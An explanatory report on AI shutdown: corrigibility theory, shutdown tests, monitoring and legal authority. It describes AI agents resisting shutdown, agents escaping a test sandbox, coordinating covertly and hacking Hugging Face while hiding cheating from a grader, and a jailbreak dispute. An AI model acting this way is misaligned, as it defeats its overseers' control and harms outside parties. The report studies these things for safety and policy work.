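| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −4 | 7.4 |

Compared with acting at once, the AI system gains 1 point by deferring to a perfect judge but loses 1.1 points by deferring to the fallible human, so it no longer has an incentive to defer. Most of the loss comes from the human stopping good plans, because nearly all the plans are good. In this example, deferring is worthwhile only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

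The result also depends on how bad the robot thinks a mistake could be. If the bad plan were worth −200, acting at once would have an expected value of −0.5, while deferring to the same fallible human would still be worth 5.6. A robot that takes the possibility of disaster seriously will therefore defer even to a human with fairly poor judgment, but one that has wrongly ruled out disaster will not, even though it may need supervision most.

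Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a less crude model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is σ²s − |μ|c. Here s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the value of the plan. A robot that is certain about U will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise found that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows her to be irrational. Less deference is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving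 car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

A robot with no idea what people want is of little use, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In the simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also allows only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's choice. If it had another way to learn about U, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself.

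Soares and colleagues had earlier doubted that uncertainty would make an agent accept being shut down. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because an attempt to switch it off would not make it doubt the instruction itself. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot aims for whatever is good for the human and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about what that is. Nobody has shown how to train a model so that these assumptions hold.

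### Thornley's theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. To find out how general the problem is, he proved three theorems about agents that need not maximise any utility function.

The opening theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of the outcomes it likes, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. This agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press.

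An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the next theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Pairing each of the six possible short runs with each of the six long runs gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are "complete", meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For instance, if it considers four facts in a short run equal to four in a long run, it must prefer five facts in the long run to four in the short one. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which gives it a possible reason to interfere with the button.

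Thornley's last theorem shows that having to sacrifice something to interfere with the shutdown button won't reliably deter an agent. A useful agent needs some patience, such as a willingness to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. The same agent would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed.

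Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would give much assurance, because there are many ways to keep people from pressing a shutdown button. Training against each known method might produce a general aversion, or only narrow aversions that don't cover new methods. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent sees an unusually good opportunity.

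Thorstad replies that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. A request would matter because, as in the off-switch game, it is evidence that something is wrong. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish tampering before a request from tampering in defiance of one. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He accepts that training may not produce agents that always do what people want, but thinks that falling short of this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

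The disagreement is largely about what can be assumed. Thorstad is assessing arguments that AI threatens human existence, and he reasonably asks their proponents to defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people. But someone designing a kill switch is building a backup in case training fails, so a design that works only if training has made the agent respect human wishes provides little extra protection.

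### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a "preferential gap" between two options, meaning that it prefers neither and may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. If it considered the options equal, a slight improvement to one would make it prefer that one. A fact-discovering agent with such a gap could lack a preference between discovering four facts in a short run and five in a long one.

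Thornley calls the resulting rule POST. Under it, the agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It tries to find as many facts as possible whether its run is short or long, but has no preference about which run it gets. It therefore has no motive to spend effort influencing the shutdown button.

Thorstad describes experiments, published in 2026, in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins in small grids, some of which had a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers scored how evenly an agent divided its choices between the possible game lengths, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that chose each half the time would score the maximum of 1, and one that always chose the longer would score 0. They also measured the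 share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its game. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, the trained agent extends the game only about half the time, even if the longer game contains a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. The result also has a drawback for safety, because an agent that delays its shutdown half the time whenever delay requires no sacrifice would not satisfy an official in an emergency, even if it would not struggle to cause the delay.

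*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested a different approach, which modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. Language models showed much less incorrigible behaviour when told to pursue the modified goal than when told to pursue the original one. The result is mainly evidence that models can follow such a goal when it is given in a prompt, and does not establish that developers could reliably train the goal into a model.

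### What shutdown tests can show

Some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, according to the studies that Thorstad reviews. Such a result shows that an existing model can behave this way under at least one set of conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it would do so when lives were at stake.

Thorstad is cautious about the most comprehensive of these studies, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. It used a single kind of task in which nothing serious could go wrong, and the resistance that persisted after explicit instructions came largely from one of the 13 models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. This suggests that conflicting instructions confused the models, rather than that they had a settled drive to survive. The finding is only partly reassuring,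 because an order given in a real emergency may also be unclear or conflict with the agent's task. Developers can at least make shutdown instructions unambiguous and test them on the agent with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed.

Passing a shutdown test is harder to interpret than failing one. If a model complies in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any sequence of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which could make it easier to cover a wider range of tasks.

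More trials would not help much in detecting an agent that complied for strategic reasons. Soares and colleagues describe the possibility that an agent behaves as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". The test results that Thorstad reviews do not show that current models are doing this, but even a perfect record of compliance could not rule it out. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat such a record as a substitute for controls outside the model.

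### Technical questions that remain unsolved

Researchers have not settled what counts as a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. Abandoning the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished structure would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should spend making sure that the systems it builds also obey shutdown orders. An agent told to ensure this no matter what might waste enormous resources rechecking the same thing.

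Thornley's worry about training is also unresolved. Developers need a way to tell whether a model has acquired a general aversion to interfering with shutdown, and how strong that aversion is. Finding out may require experiments that provoke resistance in capable models. These experiments would need funding and carry their own risks. It would also help to know whether results from coin-collecting agents hold for language models that work on long tasks, and whether an agent can be neutral about shutdown without becoming careless about finishing its work.

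The off-switch game needs a version with many decisions, several sources of information and multiple supervisors who make realistic mistakes. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, but acknowledges that this is false. Orseau and Armstrong specify that an agent should respond only to the kinds of interruption its designers have chosen. None of these models covers what an agent should do if, in a real emergency, it received a stop order from a government, an instruction to continue from its developer and a forged message from a criminal, and had to decide which to obey.

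## How an emergency would be detected and a shutdown triggered

Before an AI system is ordered to stop, a monitor has to pick up a signal and raise an alert, someone has to check that the alert is real, and a person with the authority to give the order has to decide that the danger is great enough. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while taking a test that OpenAI could have stopped at any time. OpenAI began to stop the test six days after the attack had ended, because until then nobody with the authority to stop it had understood what was happening.

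### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. An isolated environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got out and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

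The dates below come from OpenAI, except the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Dubach, a blogger relaying Hugging Face's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that they need not stop the test |
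| 5 July | An outage leads to a second alert. Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A third alert. OpenAI begins stopping the test five and a half hours later |
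| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's request. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, cited their findings that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack. None of them alerted a human, although OpenAI found that some agents had recognised the activity as wrong and declined to join. The investigators examined only part of the activity. Casar complained that OpenAI had limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July.

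Even a government with full legal power to order a shutdown could have done little during the attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Officials would not have known whom to order to shut down until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. The companies realised that OpenAI's agents were involved on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them. A shutdown authority would therefore need a quick way to compare a victim's records with those of the large developers, or it would often identify the developer responsible only after the damage was done.

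OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to stop the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Their decision to let it continue looks bad now but is fairly easy to understand. ExploitGym requires agents to break into software, so an alert about hacking-like behaviour had an innocent explanation. The staff also lacked information that colleagues had. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating, even though another team had noticed the message board in May. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

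Delays of hours also mattered. On 19 July, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. They had moved even faster on 11 July, when they were sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 29 minutes after uploading a malicious file to the company.

It took far longer to work out everything the agents had done. In September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

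### From an alert to a pause

Before July, OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. They were not running on the tests that led to the attack. In August the company extended them to all training by reinforcement learning, and all evaluations, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it also required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools for any other purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

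1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token, which is a word or part of one. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of its actions, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. When the system finds concerning activity, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
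4. If the model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any time of day.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the fifth step, staff who are unsure would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the two half-hour targets run one after the other, so even if everyone meets them, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects it, twice as long as the agents needed to obtain and share Hugging Face's credentials.

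OpenAI says that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved their ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company under commercial pressure might be tempted to reduce it.

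Monitors cannot fully rely on a model's reasoning as evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motivations. During the July tests, some agents tried to tamper with their own records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but OpenAI found no case in which this altered the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. Monitoring actions as well as reasoning offers some protection, and so does looking at many actions together, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already adopted monitoring of whole sequences for another model, after pausing internal access to it because of failures that earlier tests had missed.

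OpenAI wants to remove people from the most urgent decisions. On 26 August it said it was building towards "tiered responses" to misaligned behaviour, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. It repeated this shortly afterwards in a letter to Congress, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond, and on rules for which behaviour requires escalation, how severe it is and who can stop or restart a run.

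Automatic stopping already exists on a small scale. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release Astra with monitors that halt potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the monitor may pause a task and ask the user to review it. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. An occasional mistake is tolerable when it interrupts one customer's task, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept in a system that could switch off a model for everyone.

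### What developers must report, and how soon

Officials outside the company can act on an internal alert only if they hear about it. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. CalMatters reported that in November 2026 the panel Newsom had convened recommended cutting California's 15 days to 48 hours. This remains a proposal.

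A shorter deadline helps only if the countdown starts early enough. The table applies each limit to the Hugging Face incident, as if the law had been in force and covered it.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Time limit | Report due if the clock started at the 27 June alert | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, not yet in effect | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
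| California panel | Proposal | 48 hours | 29 June | 22 July |

Even the 48-hour reporting limit would have expired the day after OpenAI told the public, if it had run from when the company recognised its agents' role. If it had run from the June alert, officials would have had 12 days' warning of the attack. However, the staff who saw that alert did not think it was an emergency. To require a report at that stage, a law would have to cover suspicious behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, and officials would then receive many reports about nothing serious.

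SB 53 requires reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, so it would probably not have required a report about Hugging Face. Newsom's September order asked officials how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

European law has a different gap, in that it may not cover models a company hasn't released. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code adds deadlines that depend on severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether the duty covers this incident, because OpenAI never put the main model involved on the market.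 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with California and EU law, covers internally used models only in some cases. Exempting the others is awkward because companies test their newest models internally, sometimes with safeguards turned off.

Members of Congress relied on letters. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that it had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. OpenAI took three weeks to reply and did not provide the logs they wanted, and Casar noted that it did not name any government agency it had shared information with. Anthropic did not release its logs either, or say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic,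 Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The federal AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the time. Its power to order a shutdown depends on a covered incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would need to learn of one much faster than Congress did.

### When an alarm justifies a shutdown

Suppose the information does arrive in time. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. A simple rule from decision theory is to shut the system down when the probability of an emergency, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the shutdown:

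shut down if p × H > C

Here p is the probability, H is the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and C is the loss that the shutdown would cause. Dividing both sides by H gives C / H, the lowest probability that justifies acting.

In an invented case, an emergency would do $50 billion of harm, and a full shutdown would prevent all of it at a cost of $400 million. A shutdown is then worth its cost if the probability of an emergency is above a threshold of 0.4 / 50, or 0.8%. Emergencies begin on one day in 10,000. A monitor sounds an alarm on 99% of days with an emergency (its sensitivity) and on 1% of days without one. The alarm has just sounded, and an official must decide whether to shut the model down.

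Many people would guess that the alarm is very probably right, because the monitor is 99% accurate. But consider a million days. About 100 of them bring an emergency, and the monitor catches 99. The other 999,900 are ordinary days, and the monitor wrongly sounds on 1% of those, or 9,999 days. So only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real:

p = 99 / 10,098 ≈ 0.98%

The rule favours a shutdown even though about 99 in 100 alarms are false, because the 0.98% chance that an alarm is real is above the 0.8% threshold. The expected harm from ignoring the alarm is about $490 million, compared with $400 million for stopping the model.

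An official who followed this rule would shut the model down three or four times a year but face a real emergency only about once every 27 years. The shutdowns would cost roughly $1.5 billion a year and prevent an average of $1.8 billion of harm. The policy is worthwhile on these numbers, but it would be hard to defend to a public that had seen 50 shutdowns and no emergency.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few emergencies. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, such as decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. Suppose a tripwire catches only half of all emergencies but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If it went off, the chance of a real emergency would be 4.8%, nearly five times as high as before. The absence of an alarm would be less reassuring, though, because the tripwire would miss half of all emergencies.

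### Why a single alarm usually calls for a milder measure

The calculation so far compares a full shutdown with doing nothing, but an official usually has other options. Suppose that suspending the suspicious agents and limiting everyone else's requests would cost $5 million and prevent 60% of the harm. Staff investigate while these measures are in place. Their check confirms 95% of real emergencies but also wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, including the cost of the measure and any harm it fails to prevent.

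| Evidence | Chance of an emergency | Do nothing | Milder measure | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.0001% | $0.05 million | $5 million | $400 million |
| An alarm | 0.98% | $490 million | $201 million | $400 million |
| An alarm that the check rejects | 0.055% | $27 million | $16 million | $400 million |
| An alarm that the check confirms | 8.6% | $4.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $400 million |

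After a single alarm, a full shutdown is better than doing nothing, but the milder measure is better than either. A full shutdown becomes the best choice once the chance of an emergency passes about 2%, and a confirmed alarm puts the chance well above that. This supports a graduated response, in which weak evidence can justify mild, reversible measures, but more disruptive ones should usually wait until the alarm has been checked.

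The argument assumes that the milder measure will contain the harm while people investigate. If an agent could copy itself to outside servers within minutes, limiting requests might prevent almost none of the harm, and the official would again have to choose between a full shutdown and doing nothing. Waiting for confirmation could then do more harm than shutting down over a false alarm.

### Where the rule breaks down

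Nobody knows the base rate, which is how often emergencies occur before any alarm is considered. In the example, one alarm justifies a shutdown if emergencies begin on one day in 10,000, but not if they begin on one day in 12,300, and existing data cannot distinguish those two rates. The rate also differs between models. In a test with decoy targets that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra never did. An estimate based on one model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

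The monitor's accuracy is also uncertain because a developer can measure it only on the kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about or can imitate. If an agent hides what it is doing, the monitor's true sensitivity would be lower than measured in the cases that worry people most. Someone could also set off false alarms on purpose. Each would cost the company or its customers $400 million, so this would be a cheap way to damage a company or the customers who depend on its model.

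How much a second alarm adds depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, an alarm from both would raise the probability in the example from about 1% to nearly 50%. If both react to the same harmless quirk in a test environment, the second alarm gives the official almost no new information. Staff who have dismissed 99 false alarms will also be inclined to dismiss the next one, and ExploitGym gave them a ready explanation for doing so.

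If H is very large, such as $500 trillion, which is several times the world's annual economic output, the threshold falls so low that the rule calls for a shutdown even on days when the monitor raises no alarm. Some people would accept that and say nobody should run such a system. Others would conclude that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm is a poor guide to policy. The formula also requires putting a dollar value on harms that people are reluctant to price, including deaths caused by the shutdown itself if hospitals or emergency services rely on the model.

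The threshold for a shutdown also depends on whose losses count, since most of the harm from an emergency may fall on people outside the company. If the company in the example expected to pay for a tenth of the damage but the whole cost of the shutdown, its own threshold would be 8%, ten times the threshold that counts everyone's losses. Even if it assessed the evidence honestly, it could keep the model running when the public would want it stopped.

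## Who can stop a model under present law and company policy

In the United States, the decision to stop a model nearly always belongs to the developer, so it matters in practice whose losses count in that decision. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that no federal agency has the authority to license AI models. A company therefore needs no permission to release one, and the government has no license to revoke. Officials who want a model stopped can ask the company or look for a law that Congress wrote for some other purpose, and in 2026 they did both.

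### Stops that developers chose

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's possible cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

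Eleven days later, OpenAI explained that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the training environments and tried to break out of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

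This pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs after that. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a pause that also stops safety research delays the fixes needed to end it.

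OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. It said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

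OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, and outsiders have largely had to rely on its account of what stopped and for how long. Customers notice when a company withdraws a public model, but a training run has no customers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been paused. METR and Redwood Research's review of the July attack covered only a period before the pauses began.

Outsiders can more easily hold a company to a pause if it has promised one in advance. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to Transformer, under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead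 over a competitor.

The worry about falling behind less careful rivals is reasonable, but the pledge now lapses when the race is close. That is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners, so it is also when outsiders would most want the pledge to hold.

In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different approaches could put them on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. On 31 August, however, Anthropic reported that it had chosen to halt outside cybersecurity evaluations and to pause its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

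### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, although the text allows for its measures to become law later.

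The accord could help more with verification than with shutdown. None of its four layers, as reported, requires a company to be able to stop a model or specifies when it should stop one. But an auditor with access to a company's training systems could confirm that a paused run was paused, which would have been useful in August. The value of that check depends heavily on who the auditor is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, which seems to leave both choices to the companies.

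Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but also did not sign. Their companies would be important in stopping a model because they run two of the largest cloud services on which other developers' models depend.

### How export controls stopped two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

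American users were still allowed to use the model, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off access for everyone. It left its other models running. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch" and noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

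Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. The bureau sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review in Anthropic's case and that the law did not require one.

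The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the public explanation came from the two sides. Both agree that the dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

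David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less serious jailbreak. It says that the government offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It adds that the flaws the model found were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

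Anthropic added that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. That is a good objection if the jailbreak was as narrow as the company said, but if it was as severe as Sacks said, it isn't comparable to ordinary jailbreaks. An independent technical assessment before the order could have narrowed the disagreement.

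The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence, having decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for both models, but that the letter gave no details. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, after an 18-day standoff by the count of Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. One official therefore decided when the models were too dangerous and when they were safe enough, with no published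 standard for either decision.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation of the regulation odd, because the order's licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality and the order identified no military-intelligence use.

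A more basic difficulty is that export rules may not cover a customer's use of a model. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count. But a customer only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

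The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it could hardly deny the danger. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can do this slowly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

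Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead argue that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including translations and recipes, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such use.

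Courts may never settle whether the order was lawful. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce about what they called a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued, arguing that the order exceeded every possible source of statutory authority. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. As War on the Rocks notes, the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which made the case much less urgent.

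The suspension was fast, but its effect on Americans was accidental, since a company with good nationality checks could have obeyed the order and kept serving them. If the danger had come from an agent acting on its own in a Texas data centre, there might have been no foreign user to cut off. The order could also have hampered a repair. Rozenshtein observes that barring foreign staff may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

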